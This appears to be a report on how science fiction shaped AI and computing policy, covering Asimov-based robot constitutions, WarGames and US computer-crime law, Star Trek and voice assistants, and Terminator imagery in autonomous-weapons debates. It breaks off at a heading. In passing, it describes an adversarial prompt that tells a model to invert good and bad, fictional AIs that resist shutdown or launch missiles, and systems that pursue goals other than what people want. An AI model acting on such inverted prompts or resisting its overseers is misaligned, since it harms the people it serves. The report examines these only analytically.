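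For the main test, three people judged 264 answers to 51 questions drawn from just six works. All three agreed on 189 of the answers, and the headline scores are the share of those on which the model's verdict matched theirs. In the adversarial version, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

| Rules given to the model | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
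| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The machines' decisions in the original works matched the human judgements only 21.2 per cent of the time. That is a poor baseline for real systems, because writers have machines make bad decisions for the sake of the plot.

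With a normal prompt, the Three Laws scored exactly the same as a single sentence about humanity, so the model could probably answer most of the questions correctly without detailed rules. The gap between 91.0 and 95.8 per cent is nine answers out of 189, and the researchers tried 182 constitutions, so the best score may be partly luck. The jump from 79.4 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the model was asked whether an action was desirable when it had no constitution, but only whether the action broke the rules when it had one. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the second question is usually easier. The adversarial result is more impressive, but the winning constitution is about 309,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so few people would check it.

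The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise an answer that three people all found acceptable, often in a story it already knows. It does not test what a robot would do without being given options, or whether a model would act on the answer it picked. Sermanet and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their results challenge the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Their suggestion goes too far, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

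### What a rulebook for one machine leaves out

Asimov's laws deal well with machines that injure people and machines given conflicting instructions. Much of science fiction seems to share this focus. When Gemini labelled the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works, the most common were misinterpreted directives, utilitarian calculation and conflicting goals. The ten most common labels all describe the machine or its reasoning, and none concerns its manufacturer. But the researchers had asked why the machine went wrong, which made such answers likely. They also warn that because fiction needs to entertain, it may draw attention away from the more mundane problems of real robots.

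"Runaround" includes a liability case that the story does not explore. The manufacturer strengthened the Third Law to protect an expensive robot, and this nearly killed two of its own employees. Rules addressed to the robot do not cover that decision, whereas the British principles and the European resolution both deal with who is responsible for decisions like it.

The Three Laws and AutoRT's constitution also omit surveillance, although AutoRT's robots carried cameras through offices, kitchens and cafeterias where people were free to move around. The constitution was meant for selecting tasks, so Google may well have handled privacy through other policies. The British group put privacy in its second principle, and the Parliament asked for rules on the cameras and sensors in robots. Both referred to Asimov but covered harms he had left out, so quoting his laws does not seem to have limited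 what they considered.

Effects on workers got less attention, even though they were among the first harms people noticed. American unions opposed the Unimate, according to Inventors Digest. By the early 1980s each new robot at General Motors eliminated an average of 1.7 more jobs than it created, or 2.7 more in plants that ran around the clock. In his 1980 foreword, Asimov argued that a job a robot could do was beneath human dignity, and that better jobs could and should be found. The British principles do not mention employment, perhaps because designers and users can do little about it. JD Supra reported that the European Parliament's majority rejected its rapporteur's concerns about the workforce, but the final resolution asks the Commission to monitor job losses and study whether social security systems could cope with them.

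## WarGames and United States computer security policy

The United States Congress used fiction more directly than the European Parliament, which put Asimov's laws in a footnote. Members opened a 1983 hearing on computer security with a clip from the film *WarGames*, and a House committee later cited the film as evidence of what home computers could do. Popular histories also credit the film with prompting a presidential directive.

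In the film, which opened on 3 June 1983, Seattle teenager David Lightman has his home computer dial telephone numbers in search of new games. He reaches WOPR, a military computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and gets in with a password its designer left behind. The military has given WOPR control of the missiles because too many officers failed to launch theirs in a drill. Lightman starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and officers mistake the simulated Soviet attack for a real one. Even after they realise no attack is coming, WOPR tries to launch the missiles by guessing the codes, as EncycloReader's *WarGames* recounts.

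WOPR is a servant that goes too far without being hostile to its makers. The plot combines the danger of an outsider breaking into a computer with the separate danger of a computer that controls weapons and cannot distinguish a game from a war.

### Reagan's question

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June. The War Zone's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* cites the Reagan Library's list of films he saw for that date. The rest of the story comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016). Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that Reagan attended a White House meeting on another subject the following Wednesday. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing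 was possible. A week later, according to MEL Magazine, which quotes the book, Vessey replied, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the episode one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. But the many retellings of the conversation mostly repeat Kaplan's book, published 33 years later, so they add little independent support. New America also quotes Reagan as asking, "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?" If that wording is accurate, he was already concerned with the hacker in the plot rather than the machine.

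Vessey's answer would not have surprised specialists. In 1967, when the military was about to start using Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation warned that putting information online would endanger secrecy. MIT Technology Review's *Cyber insecurity* adds that Ware later advised the writers of *WarGames*. As with Minsky and HAL, the film-makers had consulted an expert, and Reagan was hearing a version of a sixteen-year-old warning. The film's contribution may have been to bring that warning to someone who could order a response.

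### Drafting NSDD-145

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he asked his question. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), describes government computers and communications as highly susceptible to interception and "unauthorized electronic access" by foreign nations, terrorists and criminals. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, in charge of securing both.

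The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has since released papers that show some of the drafting. A small working group first met on 29 August 1983, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The NSA's draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), extended the policy to computers. A CIA official described the NSA's new role as controversial in a covering note. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film.

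The timing is consistent with Kaplan's story. One would expect Reagan's question to lead to the extension to computers, but one would also expect that extension without the film. According to the signed directive, telecommunications and computing were merging, which would have made a policy on telecommunications alone too narrow. The NSA also stood to gain responsibilities from the broader policy.

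The later drafting makes it harder to believe that the film was driving the work. According to an internal CIA note (1984), the agency's deputy director got computer security removed from the draft. If the president's worry about hackers had been decisive, the drafters would hardly have dropped the subject. In February 1984 the NSA produced a new version that, according to the same note, contained "all the things we were against" in the earlier one. In April, according to another CIA memo, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency advised the Secretary of Defense not to agree to a supposedly final draft.

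A confidential draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* would have had the NSA's director approve the computer security standards that the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, issued for public use. The signed version gave that decision to a steering group of senior officials. It also softened a commitment to work with companies on protecting their systems into one to encourage and advise them.

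The dispute over civilian information continued. A CIA analysis had already noted that the draft directive covered information held outside the government and would make the NSA responsible for it. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified on how the directive could affect civil agencies with no obvious national security role. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) nevertheless judged the directive a positive step. In October 1986 officials used it to issue the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which covered a large and loosely defined category of government data.

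Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) observed that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose, so the two sides agreed that protection was needed but disagreed about who should run it. Nothing in *WarGames* is relevant to that disagreement. In 1990 the White House replaced NSDD-145 with a directive limited to national security systems.

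### The hearings and the computer crime laws

The film's role in Congress is much better documented. Representative Dan Glickman chaired three days of hearings on computer security in September and October 1983. The hearings opened with a clip of Lightman breaking into his school's computer to change a grade. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* quotes Glickman as saying he had been told the clip was "quite realistic".

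The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young hackers from Wisconsin. The group had reportedly broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York. A congressman asked Patrick when he had first questioned the ethics of this, and he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door."

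Patrick also testified that hackers had created an account at Los Alamos named "Joshua", after the password in the film, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). The Harvard Crimson (1984) places "Joshua" at Sloan-Kettering instead and says that the film prompted the intruders to choose it. On either account, real hackers were borrowing from *WarGames* within months of its release, which made the news look more like the film than it otherwise would have. The Los Alamos hackers did not get their method from the film, but used a password that the manufacturer printed in the computer's manual and staff had never changed.

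Congress was working on computer crime more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a computer crime bill held on 23 September 1982. In February 1983 the Congressional Research Service completed a 241-page study of computer security. Interest seems to have grown after the summer. The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* counts six anti-hacking bills that began moving through Congress later in 1983. The 414s were also in the news by then, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the film.

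The clearest link is in the House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*. Akarinohon's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes a passage in which the committee called *WarGames* "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial and enter other systems. Most claims about fiction's influence lack this kind of evidence, an official document from the time in which lawmakers cite a film in support of a specific bill. The report shows that lawmakers used the film to explain the threat. It does not show that the law depended on the film, and the 1982 hearing suggests that it did not.

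Congress passed the first federal computer crime statute in October 1984. The law made it a felony to obtain classified information by entering a computer without authorisation, and a misdemeanour to obtain financial records the same way or to trespass in a government computer.

Two years later, lawmakers expanded the statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) uses the 414s as an example of the danger. They had gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 past and present cancer patients and could have altered their doses. The committee also cited an American Bar Association survey in which more than half of 283 organisations reported some form of computer crime.

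The Sloan-Kettering case influenced the text of the law. The 1986 bill made it a felony to alter or destroy computer data, generally only if the losses were at least $1,000. The committee waived that requirement where the damage could affect someone's medical care, and cited Sloan-Kettering as an example of why. No provision is linked that specifically to *WarGames*.

### The hacker and the machine

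Lawmakers focused on outsiders in 1986. The new offence of trespassing in a government computer covered people outside the government and employees who entered another department's machines. It did not cover employees who looked at forbidden files in their own department. The Senate committee wanted managers to discipline those employees instead. The committee also aimed the new offence of damaging data at "outsiders". Insiders could still face charges under other provisions, such as the one on computer fraud.

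Expert witnesses had told Congress that insiders were a bigger problem than hackers. Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International had collected about 1,100 cases of computer crime, and Ware testified that people with authorised access had committed the great bulk of them. Glickman's subcommittee also found that authorised personnel remained the greatest threat, even though the media consistently focused on hackers. It recommended stricter clearance procedures for federal workers who handled sensitive data.

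So a subcommittee that opened its hearings with *WarGames* still noticed the danger that the film had mostly left out. The later gap in the trespass offence also had a reason unrelated to fiction, since two senators feared that prosecutors would use a broader law against whistleblowers. The film more plausibly affected how people outside the subcommittee judged the scale of computer crime. In an October 1983 memo, the White House lawyer and later Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the FBI had no accurate statistics on computer crime (Roberts, 1983). Without such figures, a vivid story about a teenager could easily have too much influence.

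The distinction between outsiders and insiders proved hard to maintain. In *Game over for the 'Wargames' hacking law?*, Pressman (2020) describes prosecutors and companies using the law against people whose computer use they disapproved of. He wrote on the day the Supreme Court heard a case about the law, and the Court narrowed it the following year. Pressman traces the law to Reagan's fright at *WarGames* but omits the bill Congress was considering in 1982.

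Flawed software got less attention than insiders. NSDD-145 defined security as protection against interception, unauthorised access and similar exploitation, which does not cover a program that fails without an intruder. Jimmy McClary of Los Alamos told Glickman's subcommittee that verifying software was one of the two biggest problems in computer security, but he meant checking that nobody had tampered with it. The danger of ordinary programming errors was known. Parker's list of major computer crimes, otherwise all frauds and embezzlements, included an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which he attributed to criminal negligence in programming a navigation computer.

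The published text of NSDD-145 also has nothing on computers that can launch weapons, although part of the directive remains secret. In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas raised a related worry about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. He resigned from its computing panel because he thought the software, which included elements of AI, would not be trustworthy enough (Reynolds, 2023, *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*). His objection is closer to the end of *WarGames* than anything in the computer crime laws is. The question of whether machines should decide to use force came up again decades later in the debate on autonomous weapons, and by then officials were citing *The Terminator*.

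One likely reason for the difference is that officials could check the first half of the film against real events. Teenagers were dialling into computers, and the passwords were as weak as the film suggested. WOPR's control of the missiles was invented, so Congress had no such system to shut down. Another likely reason is that prosecutors can charge a hacker with a crime, while preventing a computer from mistaking a simulation for an attack is a matter of engineering and military procedure, which the judiciary committees that wrote these laws did not oversee.

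## The Star Trek computer and voice assistants

Executives at Google and Amazon say they found a product to build in the *Enterprise*'s voice-operated computer, whereas officials had found a danger to prevent in *WarGames*. In the original 1960s *Star Trek* series, the crew could speak to the computer from any room to get information or control the ship, according to Fortune (2019). The computer fits the servant archetype closely because it has no name and rarely seems to want anything.

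### Google's ideal search engine

Most of the evidence about Google comes from Amit Singhal, who headed its search rankings team. *Google Search Future Channels 'Star Trek' Computer* (Boulton, 2011) describes a company video in which Singhal says he dreams of building such a computer. In May 2012 Google launched the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Singhal (2012) wrote that it brought the company closer to "the 'Star Trek computer' that I've always dreamt of building".

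The fullest account is an interview in Slate (2013), in which Singhal said that the Star Trek computer was "not just a metaphor" but "the ideal that we're aiming to build". The interviewer had assumed that Google's references to the series were marketing, partly because he first heard one in 2010 from a spokesman promoting Android phones. Singhal told him that engineers brought up the computer in design discussions, and gave an example: "Captain Kirk never pulled out a keyboard to ask a question." To make the product work the same way, the team had to improve speech recognition and language understanding.

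This is close to using the series as a specification, because a detail of the story becomes a technical requirement. The evidence is Singhal's description of internal discussions, not a document from one of them. Some of his colleagues support his account. John Giannandrea, who led work on the Knowledge Graph, often cited Captain Kirk's computer as a motivating idea for his early projects, according to Fortune (2015). Google also code-named its voice assistant Majel, after Majel Barrett, the actress who voiced the ship's computer.

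Singhal did not always tell the story in the same way. His 2011 essay *The Science Fiction Behind Search* recalls watching the crew beam down to planets, scan their surroundings and talk to aliens. It does not mention the computer, and its example of a machine that anticipates people's needs is a robotic butler. Google's founders described similar aims without referring to *Star Trek*. Google's *Building the search engine of the future* recalls Larry Page saying that the perfect search engine would understand exactly what people meant and return exactly what they wanted. In 2004 he imagined search becoming part of people's brains, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Google and the future of search* (2013).

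### Amazon's Echo

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, made the best-known statement linking the company to *Star Trek* on 18 May 2016, eighteen months after Amazon launched the Echo, a speaker that runs its assistant Alexa. He was speaking to Martin Baron, editor of the Washington Post, which Bezos owned, at the newspaper's Transformers conference. Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo* quotes him as saying that Amazon had hoped from the start that the device would eventually resemble the *Star Trek* computer. He also recalled playing *Star Trek* with his childhood friends. The Kindle Chronicles preserves long excerpts from the conversation.

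Two months later David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, gave a similar account in Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon's Alexa* (2016). He said the goal was a computer in the cloud that could do "exactly what the Star Trek computer did", but that it would take years. He later called the Star Trek computer Alexa's "north star", according to VentureBeat.

At the start of the project, on 4 January 2011, Bezos told three executives in an email that Amazon should build "a $20 device with its brains in the cloud" that people would control entirely by voice. The email doesn't mention Star Trek. Brad Stone, a journalist who wrote a history of Amazon, discusses it in an interview with ICE. A few weeks later, Bezos sketched the device on a whiteboard, with a speaker, a microphone and a mute button, for his assistant Greg Hart, whom he put in charge of building it.

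An earlier episode suggests that Bezos was genuinely interested in talking computers. Engineers working on the third Kindle e-reader wanted to remove a microphone that no feature would use. Bezos insisted on keeping it because he expected people to talk to their devices. Sam Bowen, a Kindle hardware director, later drew his own comparison, saying the idea felt "more like Star Trek than reality".

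Kim gives a competing account of the Echo's origin in *Amazon got the idea for Echo from an entirely different project*, citing a Bloomberg report that it was an offshoot of an attempt to project holograms into a room. Both accounts could be partly true, since the same Amazon laboratory worked on both devices. Amazon teams normally begin by writing a press release for the product they imagine, and the Echo's first press release would be better evidence of the team's aims than interviews from 2016.

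### How closely the products match

| Feature | *Enterprise* computer | Google and Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free voice | The crew say "Computer" and ask | The Echo responds to "Alexa", and since 2017 also to "Computer" |
| Hearing at a distance | Anywhere on the ship | Across a room |
| One answer instead of a list | Yes | Alexa speaks one answer; Google shows one for some questions |
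| Constant availability | Yes | Yes, with power and an internet connection |
| Screens | Throughout the ship | None on the first Echo |
| Name and personality | Neither | Alexa has both; Google Assistant has no human name |

Hearing people across a room was the hardest of these to achieve, because sound bounces off walls and ceilings and the echoes confuse speech recognition software. Jeff Adams, a speech researcher who joined when Amazon bought his company, told the project's managers that their goals were unrealistic. They told him to hire more people and take as long as he needed. Voice systems of the time were also slow, taking about 2.5 to 3 seconds to respond, according to a report by Kim quoted in *How Amazon Created Echo* (mjtsai, 2016). The team proposed a response time of two seconds, but Bezos demanded a much faster one.

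*Star Trek* crews constantly use displays, so the Echo's lack of a screen did not come from the series. In 2016 Amazon was reportedly planning an Echo with a touchscreen, partly as a hedge against Google and Apple (Fortune (2016)). The "Computer" wake word comes from the series, but Amazon added it more than two years after the Echo's launch, and Fortune (2017) groups it with jokes such as telling Alexa "beam me up".

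The companies may also have misjudged how people use the fictional machine. Bezos and several Google managers wanted a computer that could hold a conversation. For *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, Benett Axtell and Cosmin Munteanu of the University of Toronto went through thousands of lines of dialogue from *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and found that exchanges with the computer were mostly short and practical, and that it often acted without saying anything. By that measure, a kitchen timer set by voice is closer to the series than a chatty companion is.

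Google took its position on personality from fiction, or at least explained it that way. Matias Duarte, who directed the design of Android, contrasted C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, with the *Enterprise*, where every surface responds to voice (Speech Technology's *Is Google Developing a Siri Killer?*). He preferred the *Enterprise* approach because people might expect a machine with a personality to understand them as a person would. He was also distinguishing Google from Apple, whose assistant Siri had a personality and was already on sale.

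Giving a single answer caused a different problem. Singhal admired the fictional computer for giving "one right answer", but scriptwriters can have the captain ask only questions that have one. When Google asked more than 100 people to record what they wanted to know during the day, their questions included "Why are men jerks?", which has no right answer, and "Why does my tooth hurt?", which has several possible ones. A list of links lets the reader choose between answers, while a spoken reply hides the choice the company's software has made.

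### Ownership, payment and recordings

In *Computer, Stop*, the designer Hon (2020) warns colleagues against borrowing wholesale from fiction because it rarely deals with unintended consequences. The crew of the *Enterprise* use their employer's computer without paying for it, but Amazon had to decide who would pay for its devices. Limp said Amazon sold the hardware roughly at cost and made a small profit when customers bought something through it. He added that people generally bought more blue jeans after buying an Amazon device.

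The plan worked badly for years. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Those losses include Kindles and other hardware as well as Echos. Many people used Alexa mainly for free services such as timers and weather forecasts.

By late 2026 Amazon was relying on subscriptions and shopping. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) says that every member of Prime, Amazon's paid delivery and entertainment service, gets Alexa+, a version rebuilt around large language models, at no extra charge. In Japan, people without Prime will pay 3,000 yen a month once early access ends, according to the news site ケータイ Watch (2026). *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a related assistant, Alexa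 for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in a year, and that Amazon had blocked a rival company's shopping agent from its store. A shop's own assistant has a conflict of interest that the ship's computer does not, and it may not recommend what an independent assistant would.

Amazon used recorded speech from the start of the Echo's development, because speech software learns from examples. Before the launch, it rented homes around Boston and paid people to read scripts aloud. The readers did not know that prototypes hidden under cloth were recording them, according to WBUR's *The Prime Effect* (2021). The programme multiplied Amazon's speech data by 10,000.

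In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all of their data when parents asked. The commission said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa, since children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and change its practices. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Alexa+, it withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo devices keep their recordings off its servers. Amazon (2026) says that Bee, its wearable device that summarises the owner's conversations, instead processes audio in real time and then deletes it.

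*Star Trek* alone does not explain these problems. Bezos included a mute button in his first sketch, so he had thought of privacy before there was a product. Fiction also offered warnings about machines that observe everyone around them, such as HAL in *2001*, which reads the astronauts' lips and learns that they plan to disconnect it. Amazon's executives chose to cite the friendlier computer, and they had a commercial reason to keep recordings whatever fiction they preferred.

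### Female voices

In its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, UNESCO urged companies to stop making voice assistants female by default. The title was Siri's reply to a sexual insult. UNESCO argued that obliging female assistants reinforce the idea that women should be eager to help and should tolerate abuse.

Barrett's performance is an obvious precedent for these voices, but it does not explain Alexa's personality. Bezos considered naming the device Samantha, after the witch in the sitcom *Bewitched*. *Amazon's on a mission to make Alexa on your Echo more human* (pbokelly, 2017) excerpts a newspaper article that refers to Alexa's "human name and female persona". In the same article, Heather Zorn, an Alexa executive, said the team's guiding idea was still the behind-the-scenes computer from *Star Trek*. Amazon has said it chose a woman's voice because its research found that customers responded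 better to one. If that is right, it might have chosen the same voice without *Star Trek*, though decades of fictional female computers may have influenced what customers liked.

### Would the Echo have existed without the series?

Companies would almost certainly have built talking assistants without Star Trek. Neural networks were making speech recognition much more accurate in the early 2010s. In late 2010, Hart showed Bezos Google's voice search over lunch by saying "pizza near me" to his phone. Apple launched Siri in October 2011, when Amazon's team was still forming. Stone's *Amazon Unbound* traces the Echo to Bezos's excitement about voice recognition and his wish to exploit Amazon's lead in cloud computing. Limp similarly named machine learning and the cloud as the two inputs to the idea. Companies were also looking for the next big computing platform after mobile phones, according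 to a Bloomberg article quoted in *The Real Story of How Amazon Built the Echo (Bloomberg)* (pbokelly, 2016).

The separate speaker is harder to explain, because Apple, Google and Microsoft had all built their assistants to improve smartphones. *Star Trek* can't explain the difference, since Google's managers had been citing the ship's computer since at least 2011, but the company wasn't reported to be working on a rival speaker until March 2016, after the Echo had become popular (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Google Is Reportedly Developing a Rival for the Amazon Echo*). A better explanation for Amazon starting in the home is that it had no phone on the market in 2011 and Bezos thought talking to a phone might be socially awkward.

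The series more plausibly affected how much Bezos wanted the device to do. Stone says the engineers and marketers wanted a practical music player, while Bezos wanted a general assistant that people could talk to, and the two sides compromised. Bezos's willingness to spend heavily is weaker evidence of the show's influence, because Amazon started its Fire Phone at about the same time and Limp called the two projects equally big risks. Nobody seems to have credited the phone, which failed, to *Star Trek*.

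When Alexa launched in 2014, it was not the conversational computer Bezos wanted. In 2017, the BBC's *Amazon's race to make Alexa smarter* described it as "still a shadow" of what its makers hoped for. Fluent conversation came with large language models, which grew out of research on translation and text prediction. Amazon adopted them for Alexa+ after OpenAI had released a voice mode for ChatGPT, and Google has been replacing Assistant with Gemini.

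## The Terminator and the debate on autonomous weapons

In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and military officials have both had to explain that they are not talking about the Terminator. The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Some weapons of this kind are older than the film. American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since about 1980, and in its automatic mode it can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for an order.

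### How campaigners used the image and avoided it

By 2007 journalists were using *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a machine revolt, to liven up stories about military robots, but nobody had yet organised a campaign against such weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, argues in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that the hype at first put campaigners off. A group of scientists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and asked disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction.

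The scientists themselves were concerned about the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the committee, said in 2008 that he saw no way for autonomous robots to do this. Human Rights Watch and other groups later took up the argument and launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. They brought a life-size talking robot to the Houses of Parliament in London. Conor Fortune wrote in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (2013) that the event had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film".

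According to Carpenter, the campaigners chose the name "killer robots" partly as a defence. Journalists and critics would bring up science fiction anyway, so they thought it better to mention it first before moving on to real weapons. In meetings with governments, they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and the legal principle of proportionality. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said the campaign had explained in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator.

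Governments held their first UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*. Inside the meeting, Good Authority reports, only the campaign's critics brought up science fiction. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

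Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), so her account probably reflects how they saw themselves. She says they generally avoided science fiction metaphors apart from the campaign's name. But her bibliography lists two 2014 pieces by Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". They appeared on the websites of the campaign and Human Rights Watch, so newspaper editors did not write those headlines. The campaign seems to have kept science fiction out of its legal arguments more strictly than out of its publicity.

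### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute had seen many Terminators in articles about its work and tried to replace the image with a different one. In November 2017, the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about drones small enough to fit in a hand. They showed it in Geneva the week a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons first met.

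The film opens with a company executive demonstrating a drone on stage. The drone flies to a dummy, recognises it as the target and fires a small explosive charge into its head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians in the US Capitol and students who have shared a political video. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists in separate pieces.

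In Kirby's terms this is a diegetic prototype, since the audience sees the device work perfectly, but the film-makers wanted to prevent the product rather than sell it. The danger comes from people who can buy a cheap weapon that does exactly what they ask, and the drones never rebel.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the plot of *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous killer drones, relied on governments mass-producing the drones and nobody having a defence against them. Stuart Russell and three colleagues replied that he was too confident that defences would work and that governments would hold back. People watched the film online millions of times, but nobody seems to have measured whether it changed any delegation's position on autonomous weapons.

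### What the Pentagon's directive covers

Scharre had also led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09. In his later book, quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), he says he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He wonders whether people would fear the machines at all if James Cameron had not made the films.

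The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes in on a ship its crew has chosen. The directive does not ban either kind, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

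The policy does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not require the special review for software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile.

Real military failures could explain these rules without any influence from fiction. One of the rules' stated purposes is to reduce the chance of failures that lead to unintended attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen.

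Officials later referred to the Terminator more clearly. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking US officer, used the term "Terminator conundrum" for the question of what happens when a machine with AI can kill and nobody knows what is in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, even bad ones. Work also said that people who heard him talk about military AI thought of Skynet, while he thought more of Iron Man, a human superhero in a powered suit.

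Selva worried mainly about giving up human control, while Work worried mainly about losing to a rival that had already given it up. Reynolds warns that talk of enemy Terminators can make developing military technology faster seem like the way to stay safe. Because the Terminator image can be used to support both restraint and an arms race, it probably did not determine which one the Pentagon chose.

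### Testing the "killer robots" label

Calling the weapons "killer robots" made almost no difference to respondents' answers in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, although critics of the campaign had assumed that its name frightened people. Carpenter ran the survey and published the result on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Half the respondents were asked about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots", and another question varied the wording in a similar way. Overall, 55 per cent opposed developing such weapons, including nearly 40 per cent who were strongly opposed.

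Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in 2018 in *International Studies Quarterly* and summarised it for the political science site Good Authority. They had asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers could then look for three separate effects:

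| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons" in the question | No significant difference |
| Film questions before or after the weapons questions | No significant difference overall |
| People who had seen more or less science fiction | Those who had seen a lot were more opposed, and more so if the film questions came first |

The last effect appeared only among the most dedicated viewers. When respondents explained in their own words why they opposed the weapons, few cited science fiction. In the 2013 survey, most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and accountability for mistakes. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike the weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves.

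Their result is good evidence against the idea that campaigners scared the public with a label, but weaker evidence about the influence of fiction in general. With 500 people in each group, a difference in opposition would need to be about six percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the survey could have missed a smaller effect. The design also matches the 2013 survey so closely that the 2018 paper may well be a deeper analysis of the same answers rather than an independent replication.

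The finding about science fiction fans needs the most caution. Researchers can randomize which question people see first but not how much science fiction they have watched, and fans may differ from other people in many ways. If the keenest viewers were a tenth of the sample, each half would include only about 50 of them, and a gap of less than 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that nearly every American already knows about the Terminator. A brief reminder may have no effect because the image influenced people long ago. A survey of the public also cannot show what influenced the officials and diplomats who write the rules.

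Other wording does change people's minds. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary (*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that most such experiments use American respondents and that many describe "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Military context seems to matter more to most people than whether the question sounds like a film.

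### The UN talks in 2026

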